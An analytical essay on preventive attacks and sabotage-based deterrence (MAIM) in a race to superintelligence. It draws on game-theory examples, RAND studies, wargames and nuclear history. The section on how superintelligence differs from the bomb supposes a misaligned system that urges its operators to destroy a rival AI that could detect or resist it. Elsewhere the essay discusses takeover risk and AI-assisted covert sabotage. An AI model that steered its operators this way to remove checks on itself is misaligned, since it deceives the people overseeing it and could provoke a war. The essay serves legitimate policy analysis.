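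Attacks would stay tempting for longer if the laggard lost little by launching them. If it loses 0.05 instead of 1 by launching a covert cyberattack, the attack is worthwhile at every stage in the table. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller similarly argues that defences that make an attack unlikely to succeed discourage it only if the attacker would lose a lot by trying. Mueller adds that threats of retaliation may not deter a state that expects nobody to identify it, although attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

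### What the laggard's leaders would have to believe

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which the race to AGI might lead to preventive war. It concludes that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's, so by its account the rival that has fallen behind is the less likely attacker.

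The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables in RAND's version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*:

- the nature of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective the available preventive strategies are
- what those strategies cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems

The bargaining example represents the first three as the laggard's future share, its chance of winning and *c*. It leaves out the fourth by assuming that the leader will take everything it can. Suppose instead that the laggard thinks the leader might voluntarily leave it a half share in every later period. With *c* at 2, the laggard should attack only if it thinks the leader is more than 56 percent likely to take everything. A laggard that has lived peacefully beside a stronger neighbour for decades might put the chance well below that.

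According to the RAND version, preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments, because not telling politicians about powerful AI seems crazy, but explaining it to them could make an attack more likely.

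Even people who study the question differ greatly on how likely superintelligence is to give a country a decisive advantage. Delaney puts the chance above 50 percent but gives no exact figure, while one reader of Delaney's essay who had investigated the same subject put it below 10 percent. In the first bargaining example, suppose the laggard keeps half the stake whenever the lead isn't decisive and loses everything when it is. Attacking is worth at most 3 if *c* is 2 or more. Waiting is worth about 5 if the chance of a decisive lead is 10 percent and 3.25 if it is 50 percent. The value of waiting falls below 3 once the chance passes 56 percent, so a laggard that agreed with Delaney might well attack.

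Another reader expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that are almost invisible at first and grow slowly. Rivals would then see it as they saw the spread of computers through armed forces, not as they saw the first nuclear weapons. This seems plausible if the leader is a company that sells access to its system, but much less plausible if the host state takes over the system and stops the sales.

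Mueller lists four capabilities that enthusiasts say AGI could give a state: military and cyber power that nobody could resist, defences that would stop a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and control of information strong enough to "reprogram" a rival's politics. A laggard would not have to believe in all four to feel threatened. A credible report of nearly perfect missile defences might frighten a nuclear-armed laggard even if the leader's economy was barely growing.

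Mueller's earlier RAND paper, *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), classifies how a state might respond when a rival seems about to win the race, or when it has itself won and others challenge its lead. The paper focuses on preventive action and draws on earlier power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons. It concludes that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they do not know how large or close the danger is. It also predicts that the transition will be dangerous both before and after AGI appears.

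### Reasons to hold back

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since nobody has experience of it. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless.

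Inventing superintelligence would weaken some of these reasons not to attack. Disbelief would fade once the system existed, although a rival could still think the leader was exaggerating. The work would also look less harmless if the leader began using the system for weapons. But the programme would be harder to destroy, and the leader's nuclear weapons would be as dangerous as before.

Nuclear danger does not always prevent confrontation. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI is visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

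Desperation can lead a weaker state into a war that it will probably lose. Mueller cites Japan's decision to fight the United States in 1941 and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel much as Japan's leaders did. In the bargaining example, if the laggard has a 30 percent chance of winning and *c* is 1, attacking is worth 2, which is twice as much as waiting if the laggard expects to have nothing after the first period.

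Mueller is nevertheless fairly optimistic about deterrence. States are often hostile to each other but rarely go to war, particularly over the past 80 years, and leaders usually avoid risks they know are large. He sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well over AI unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. Wars between great powers should remain the easiest to deter, because everyone can see that they would be terrible. Smaller attacks are harder to deter because they look safer, but one could escalate into a war between great powers.

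A laggard could also recover by following quickly behind the leader, as Mueller suggests China might, or by stealing the leader's system. Suppose *c* is 2 and the laggard has an even chance of copying the system in time to keep half of every later period, and otherwise keeps nothing. Waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 3.25, so the laggard waits. If better security at the leader's laboratories cuts the chance to 20 percent, waiting is worth at most 1.9, and the laggard attacks. Making the system harder to steal therefore gives the laggard more reason to bomb it.

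A rival that has fallen behind could also prepare to live with its disadvantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes. The strategy is meant for the run-up to AGI. If a rival that had fallen behind used it between superintelligence and an AI takeover, it could expect to keep a larger share of the future, which would make waiting more attractive.

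The leader can influence the decision too. Mueller describes three approaches a state can take to avert a preventive attack:

- protecting its AI, so that an attack would probably fail
- threatening retaliation, so that an attack would cost too much
- offering reassurance and rewards, so that not attacking looks better

A defender must build its protection before any attack and may still leave a weak point for the attacker to target. If the leader instead relies on threats, but threatens only to destroy the laggard's AI in return, a state that is losing the race might gladly give up its own AI to destroy the leader's more advanced one. The leader would have to threaten something the laggard valued more, and the laggard might not believe that the leader would escalate so far.

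Reassurance addresses the commitment problem most directly, but Mueller warns that a state's reputation changes slowly and that foreigners will notice whatever confirms their suspicions. Rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. Such rewards help the leader restrain the laggard, which would lose them by attacking. The laggard still needs a reason to think that the leader will keep providing them once it no longer fears an attack.

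### How officials and players respond in exercises

American analysts have begun to consider what the United States should do if it falls behind. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes of CNAS wrote that if China made a surprise breakthrough, the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, including preventive strikes before the system was finished. No one can know whether a government would follow such advice, but exercises give some idea of how officials might argue about it.

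The largest series of simulations comes from RAND, whose *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds with policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports describe exercises in which players act as the president's senior national security advisers. They receive news of a crisis, discuss what it means, consider options prepared by their staffs and recommend a response to the president.

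Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks the government for help after crossing a performance threshold that it says represents AGI.

The players had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable and the company's claim. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Players who expected such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views on this also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. This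 fits Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on leaders' beliefs.

The players who worried most about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China, while those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Two governments with the same information about a rival's superintelligence could therefore make opposite choices, depending on whether they feared the rival or the AI itself more.

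Six discussions can't show how often a real government would attack. The players risked nothing, and in their scenario one country is pursuing AGI and a company in the other claims to have it, but neither side is confirmed to have superintelligence. Cyber Surprise, another scenario in the series, is closer to the position of a country that has fallen behind, because its officials face a sudden Chinese lead. In RAND's newsletter on AGI, Girven presents the exercises as a source of structured feedback for a policy field that is "still largely speculative".

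In the game Intelligence Rising, teams representing governments and technology companies compete to develop advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams playing governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and the game's developers say that concern about this has grown over time. They designed the game partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks, so players may be more willing than real officials to believe that the leader's system will change everything. A real government that had fallen behind and believed this would have the same reason to attack, but it would also risk losing cities.

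## Why the leader might attack or hold back its rivals

Burdette and Demelash think a state with a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than its rivals are, even though it already has what they want. The leader might decide to act while it can if it believes that its lead is temporary, that a second superintelligence would end its monopoly and double the risk of an AI takeover, and that stopping the rival now would take little effort.

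### Whether the leader's argument works

In the earlier game between a leader and a laggard, staying safely ahead was worth 10 to the leader and a tie was worth 6. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack lowers the leader's payoff by 1 and has a 50 percent chance of stopping the rival for good. If *p* is the probability that the rival would otherwise catch up, attacking changes the leader's expected payoff by 0.5 × 4*p* − 1, which is positive only if *p* is above 50 percent. A leader that thinks *p* is 10 percent should expect to lose 0.8 by attacking.

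A leader that expects to lose its lead may still do better to wait, because its system is improving and the rival might be easier to stop in three months than today. If *p* is 80 percent, attacking now gains 0.6. Suppose waiting three months raises the chance of success to 90 percent and halves the leader's losses from attacking, and the rival has only a 5 percent chance of catching up in the meantime. Waiting and then attacking gains about 2.2. Attacking at once makes sense only if the leader's advantage has nearly stopped growing.

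The fear of a takeover is harder to dismiss, because a takeover would be just as bad for a leader far ahead of its rivals. If each of two systems has a 10 percent chance of causing one, and they fail independently, the combined risk is 19 percent, about double the risk from one system. If the rival builds in a hurry and its system has a 30 percent chance, the combined risk is 37 percent. But if the rival has copied the leader's system, the two will share most of their flaws, and the second may add much less risk.

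Even a leader that is sure of staying ahead could therefore have a reason to attack. If a takeover is worth −20 to the leader and a second system adds nine percentage points to the risk of one, that system lowers the leader's expected payoff by 0.09 × 30 = 2.7. A 50% chance of preventing the system is then worth 1.35, slightly more than the leader loses by attacking. If the system added five points, the same chance would be worth only 0.75. The leader might reduce the risk by as much if it gave the rival its safety methods, which would not start a war.

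The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the leader would lose little by stopping a rival. If the leader counts a nuclear strike on its cities as a loss of 50, even a 2 percent chance of provoking one is an expected loss of 1. A rival that survives can rebuild, and other countries may start programmes of their own, so the leader might have to attack repeatedly.

Some rivals would be less risky to attack than others. *Replication Data for: Unfair fights* summarises a bargaining model in which preventive conflict is more likely when the initial gap in power is larger, because the gap affects the losses from a war and how certain its outcome is. In that model, a rising state about to catch up is not an especially likely target. By the same logic, a leader would be more tempted to attack laboratories in a weak country without nuclear weapons than those in China.

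### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That period is the closest precedent for a leader deciding whether to stop its rivals from catching up.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had nuclear weapons, and he was prepared to carry out the threat. He hoped to prevent a later war in which both sides had them. The political scientist George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), which Blackwell reviews in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, also lists Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, as advocates of preventive war.

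The idea had supporters inside the government too. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. In December 1947 the board advised that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense", and that the United States must be ready to use them before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider this advice and marked the relevant paragraphs for him. Preventive war never became official policy, and Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". In 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb, General Orvil Anderson lost his post as head of the Air War College for recommending preventive war in an interview.

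The US nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds because the stockpile was small at first. The US Department of Energy puts it at 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from NRDC, an American environmental group, gives 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 for the same years. Few people knew the number at the time. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 law that put the weapons under civilian control, complained in 1949 that only a handful of officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

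It was also unclear whether the bombs would win a war. The Harmon Report, a May 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry and might strengthen the population's will to fight. Gentile adds that, according to early postwar studies, the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe. The United States therefore probably did not have a decisive strategic advantage, despite its monopoly.

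The United States made an offer instead of issuing an ultimatum. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security. It would license and inspect the rest, and only it could research atomic explosives. No country could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would wait until the controls were working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its knowledge (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

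The Soviet Union instead wanted the bomb banned first, and would not give up its veto. It abstained from the vote on the proposal on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed by early 1947, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

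The Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan still made sense. The Americans would have kept their bombs while an international authority took over the Soviet programme, and the Soviets would have had only a promise that the Americans would later give up those bombs. A laggard would face the same problem if a leader offered to share its superintelligence after everyone else had stopped developing their own.

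*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), which a University of Maryland scholar wrote for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, considers why Washington didn't impose the Baruch Plan by threatening to destroy Soviet cities one after another. The shortage of bombs is only part of the explanation, because Truman could have ordered more sooner. The scholar thinks the most important reason was that Americans did not see themselves as people who start wars. Quester also concluded that a liberal democracy could not have begun such a war in cold blood. The two opinions may not be independent, since Quester taught at Maryland and the scholar, whose name the released copy omits, had already written about the subject at length.

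This explanation is hard to test, because American officials never had to choose at the last moment. They thought they had years left. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the CIA's estimates:

| Date of estimate | When the CIA expected the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, and almost certainly not before 1951 |
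| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, and mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates and almost four years before the date the CIA considered most likely. The 1948 text in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date.

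The analysts' biggest mistake was to underestimate the Soviet Union's uranium supply. The United States and Britain had taken control of foreign sources of high-grade ore and restricted exports of equipment, and the analysts assumed that this was holding the Soviet programme back. In January 1947 they learned that a chemical plant in eastern Germany was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was making uranium metal, perhaps 60 tons a month. The analysts trusted prewar geological surveys instead and concluded that the programme was going badly, but the Soviet Union was already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

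Steury also thinks the analysts relied too heavily on how long the Americans had taken to build a bomb. The Soviet scientists had help from spies and captured Germans, and they knew for certain that a bomb could work. A laggard would likewise know that superintelligence was possible. The leader's system might make better use of evidence like the calcium shipments, but its operators would still have to believe a conclusion that contradicted their other information.

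### Attacks on other countries' nuclear programmes

Governments have been more willing to attack small nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons, most of them during wars. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Israel was not fighting a larger war when it destroyed an Iraqi reactor at Osiraq in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Fuhrmann's count predates the Israeli and US bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

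Governments also considered many attacks they never made. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on a Pakistani enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. The Kennedy administration considered using tactical nuclear weapons against China's nuclear facilities, or sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. In 1969, when China already had the bomb, the Soviet Union considered attacking its nuclear facilities. The last two cases most resemble a leader facing a major rival, and in both the stronger state held back.

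In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) analysed attacks on nuclear programmes that states made or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to target a programme if they had fought its owner before, if the owner was an autocracy, or if the two had very different interests. In the 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers, contrary to what earlier scholars had argued.

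This seems to conflict with some individual cases. Fuhrmann reports that the United States left the Chinese and North Korean programmes alone partly because an attack looked too damaging to its own interests, and that India feared international condemnation. Such fears can stop particular attacks without explaining the overall pattern. The study also covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it can't show that a leader would ignore the threat of nuclear retaliation.

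Past attacks are a poor guide to whether the next one would work, because attackers tend to choose easy targets. Iraq and Syria each had a nuclear programme that depended on a single facility, and neither was close to a bomb. Iran had six important sites when Fuhrmann was writing. An attacker with an 80 percent chance of destroying each one would have had only a 26 percent chance of destroying all six. The record also leaves out states that never began a programme because they feared an attack, and governments may have kept other abandoned plans secret.

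Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, questions whether even the best-known successful attack, Israel's strike on the Osiraq reactor, delayed an Iraqi bomb by much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. An attack can also drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security, as the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns. A leader that destroyed a laggard's known data centres might know less about the laggard's progress than before.

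### How superintelligence differs from the bomb

A laggard that stole a superintelligence could run it as soon as it had enough chips, whereas the Soviet Union, even with stolen nuclear secrets, had to mine uranium and build reactors before it could test a bomb. The leader's warning time could therefore shrink from years to days. Bombing would also achieve less, because the laggard could keep copies of the software elsewhere.

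The leader would also have less time to think. The Bikini board delivered its advice more than a year after the tests, which would be too late for a leader with a six-month lead.

The American government owned its bombs, but a private company might own the first superintelligence. The company would have no legal right to attack anyone, but it would have commercial rivals at home and might be able to sabotage them without its own government noticing.

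Unlike Truman's bombs, a superintelligence could also advise its operators. It might estimate the rival's progress, calculate the chance of success and plan the attack. If it were misaligned, it could have its own reason to recommend attacking, because a second superintelligence might be the only thing capable of detecting or resisting it. If its operators followed that advice, they would be removing a possible check on their own system.

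The moral objection that probably held Truman back from preventive war against the Soviet Union would be much weaker against sabotage, because disabling a data centre might kill nobody, while a war in the 1940s would have killed people in dozens of cities. Open war would be more dangerous than it would have been then, because a major rival today would probably have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked during the American monopoly.

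### Slowing a rival without force

A leader might prefer to slow its rivals down. In the earlier game, a longer lead let the leader pause safely and raised its payoff from 7 to 8.7. Slowing the laggard would have the same effect. But if a war would be as bad for the leader as a takeover, slowing the laggard is worthwhile only if the chance of causing a war is less than about 6 percent.

Export controls on chips are the main present-day example. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

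A leader could use controls like these to preserve its lead, although these were not a response to superintelligence. If a laggard needed six months to reach the leader's present level, controls that halved its speed would make that twelve. They would also limit how many copies of a stolen system the laggard could run. They would do less against a laggard that already had enough chips or could make its own. The leader might also overestimate their effect, as the CIA did with uranium.

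Chip controls would also be hard to limit to military uses. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. A laggard could therefore see the controls as an attack on its whole economy. If it concluded from them that it would never catch up, it would also have less reason to wait before attacking.

The leader could also deny rivals access to its own system, which would stop them from using it for research or training their models on its answers. But a laggard that can buy most of the benefits of superintelligence has less need to build its own, so refusing all sales might make it try harder. The leader could instead sell medical or engineering services and withhold help with AI research, although it would have to recognise AI research requests disguised as permitted work.

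The leader might do better to buy out a rival than to slow it. If competition authorities allowed it, a company could acquire a competitor, hire its best researchers or buy up the computing power it needs. The leader could also pay a rival state to stop. In the short-lead version of the game, a laggard gets 2.8 by chasing a paused leader and 2 by stopping, so a payment worth slightly more than 0.8 would persuade it to stop. The leader would be left with about 9.2, more than it gets by pushing on or by slowing the laggard. The 1994 bargain with North Korea is a partial precedent. It temporarily ended a crisis in which American officials had considered military action. The payment would have to continue for as long as the laggard could restart its programme.

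Covert interference lies between these measures and open attack. A leader might disrupt a rival's supplies, damage its equipment or corrupt its research, and hope that the rival blamed bad luck. Superintelligence could make such operations more precise and harder to trace. They would do less harm than a war if they stayed secret, but the leader could not easily tell how much it had delayed the rival. A rival that discovered one operation might also blame the leader for every later accident.

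## Deterring a leader by threatening to sabotage its AI

A laggard could also sabotage the leader's work, and it might gain more by threatening sabotage than by carrying it out. The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) modelled it on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

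### What the proposal claims

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the great powers already live under MAIM, because each could disable the other's AI projects and would have reason to. They also argue that the powers should preserve this situation and make it more stable. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter statement of the case by its proponents, is more cautious, predicting only that MAIM will become the default.

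Both claims assume that rivals would fear domination if the leader keeps control of its system and a shared disaster if it doesn't, so rivals have reason to stop the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think the most plausible route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research and development without people. They think it is also a plausible route to losing control.

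To make MAIM more stable, its proponents want states to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and to agree on a series of increasingly severe responses. They also want states to build data centres away from cities, allow some inspection, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic.

For the threat to deter a leader, four things have to be true:

1. Rivals can see a bid for dominance in time to act.
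2. They can disable it.
3. The leader believes that they would.
4. They can make the threat, and if necessary carry it out, without starting a much larger war.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, divides the argument differently and estimates the probability of each step. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then back down rather than risk a world war. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps hold, so the three can be multiplied, which gives about a 25 percent chance that all of them hold. If the three estimates were equal, each would have to exceed 79 percent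 for the conclusion to be more likely than not.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance, such as fully automated AI research |
| Response | Retaliation afterwards | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| Visibility of the trigger | High: sensors detect missiles in flight | Low: progress is gradual and partly hidden |
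| Whether the threat survives a first strike | Yes, if enough weapons are hidden or mobile | Probably, but it may not survive the rival's success |
| What the target stands to lose | Its cities | Possibly only the project |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a visible trigger, an identifiable attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They doubt that it has the other three.

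Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM and MAD work differently. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which they call preemption but which is prevention in the sense used here. They also expect less of MAIM than of MAD, since it only has to hold for some years, until states can move to something they can verify. They add that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because a leader can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. A leader can fear an unknown attacker, but it won't know whose demands to meet.

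In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr objects to MAIM's structure because it inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first safely. MAIM instead relies on first strikes for enforcement.

A laggard's means of sabotage would mostly survive an attack on its own AI, because its missiles and intelligence services are not in its data centres. But the threat could still expire. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued in a 2025 commentary that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then block the attack.

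### Seeing the bid in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals would watch the wrong things. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and from ways of learning with less data. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials from two American administrations in January 2025, partly because its makers had needed much less infrastructure than American companies did. Research also takes place in many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it in time. Spying is also dangerous, since a state that watches a rival's project closely enough to judge it could also steal from it.

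Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for dominance, or that they might not notice a new kind of model until it was too late.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that one suspicious project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that analysts recognise 90 percent of real bids but mistake 10 percent of harmless projects for bids. For every 1,000 suspicious projects, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two thirds of any sabotage based on those alarms would hit harmless projects. If half the suspicious projects were real bids, 90 percent of the alarms would be correct. The same analysts' alarms would be much more reliable once superintelligence was common knowledge and bids for dominance were no longer rare.

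Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They have a point, since spies and generals would make these mistakes anyway. But states need accurate intelligence more under a policy of acting on what they see than under a policy of waiting. On speed, Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, while their critic David Abecassis fears it could take days to weeks.

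The threshold for sabotage may also be unclear. Wildeford and Delaney describe "salami slicing", in which a leader advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Recent experience supports them. Anthropic estimates that its model already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, and nobody has attacked the company's data centres in response. A rival that objects only to full automation would have to choose a threshold for attacking between a quarter and all of the work, using figures that the leader supplies.

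AI researchers disagree about whether such red lines would help. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger it is meant to mark. A researcher at a leading laboratory expected verification to be a nightmare.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney notes that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, yet the risk restrains it. But both examples concern acts that everyone recognises as hostile. Training a better model is routine for an AI company, so its government may not realise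 that it is near a rival's limit.

### Disabling the project

Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's frontier AI projects very vulnerable to sabotage. The data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to put underground easily, the projects depend on few suppliers, and most laboratories have lax security. Protecting the projects would take time and money that a leader would rather spend on research.

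Mazarr and his colleagues doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a leader could rebuild what it lost, move its work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, MAIM would depend only on the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

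Even reliable sabotage might not deter. The RAND commentary argues that a state which gives up its AI project loses the same thing as a state whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well carry on and hope. Let *V* be the value of finishing the project, *d* the chance that sabotage stops it, *L* any further loss the leader suffers if it is stopped, and *R* what the leader gets by holding back. The threat deters only if

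(1 − *d*)*V* − *dL* < *R*.

In the RAND objection, *L* and *R* are both zero, so the leader carries on unless sabotage is certain to work. The table shows how large *L* must be when *V* is 10.

| Chance that sabotage works | Further loss needed if holding back brings nothing | Further loss needed if holding back brings an agreement worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 2.5 | None |
| 50 percent | 10 | 4 |
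| 10 percent | 90 | 60 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that an offer can achieve much of what a threat can. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would be willing to limit its own AI in return for American restraint. A laggard that sabotaged the leader while racing ahead itself would be offering nothing in return, and Delaney thinks this would probably lead the United States to escalate.

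Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Early, limited responses would make the riskiest methods less attractive, force the state to spend on protection, and reveal its intentions to everyone else. This is a more modest goal than preventing a bid for dominance, and achieving it might only delay one.

### Making the threat believable

A state that threatens sabotage has to expect threats in return. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear retaliation. The United States may also start defending its AI sector more explicitly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear posture against theft and sabotage a significant gap. It recommends a detailed,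 mostly secret plan for officials and a short, deliberately less specific public warning that attacks would bring consequences such as sanctions.

Existing norms also make the threat hard to believe, because governments treat training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so Washington might think the next one is a bluff.

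Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once officials understand the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They think intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects or prepare to disrupt them. They also reject the RAND commentary's description of such threats as "unilateral and coercive", because they regard the pursuit of total dominance as the coercive act and sabotage as self-defence. A laggard might sincerely see sabotage that way too. But deterrence depends on what the leader thinks the laggard will do, and a leader that considers its project peaceful may not expect anyone to start a war over it.

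A laggard could build credibility gradually by starting with small actions and making them more severe. Delaney thinks this would give both sides time to negotiate before an all-out war. But it would also give the leader time to protect its system, and if the system were improving fast, the laggard might lose its chance while still proving that it was serious.

### Avoiding a wider war

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's laboratories with something close to paranoia and nobody would know when the moment to attack had come. Arnold describes how expecting an attack could itself lead to one, because a state that looks close to superintelligence may expect its rival to attack and decide to attack first.

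Hendrycks and Khoja say that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' best systems. By their account, agreed escalation ladders and inspections would give frightened states something to do before going to war. This is a good argument for inspections and for talking to rivals, but it is less convincing as a defence of the threat itself, because states could talk and allow inspections without threatening to attack each other's data centres.

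Whether MAIM could be an equilibrium depends on the values in the inequality above. If *V* is 10, *R* is 3 and *L* is 5, the leader holds back as long as it thinks sabotage is more than 47 percent likely to work. So an equilibrium can exist, contrary to the strongest versions of the criticism, but only while the leader's estimate stays above that level. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats mutual threats of sabotage as one possible future for AI governance, also concludes that stability would require each side to have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage. Better protection, a hidden site or a change of government could remove either.

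Delaney thinks a lasting regime would depend on verification, because a state that can't confirm its rival's compliance is under pressure to break out first. To judge whether the regime would be worth having, Delaney compares a war that goes nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does nothing to stop. Someone who thinks AI is nearly impossible to control without a long pause might accept a fair risk of war to get the slowdown, but someone who thinks controlling AI is easy, or a nuclear war unbearable, would not.

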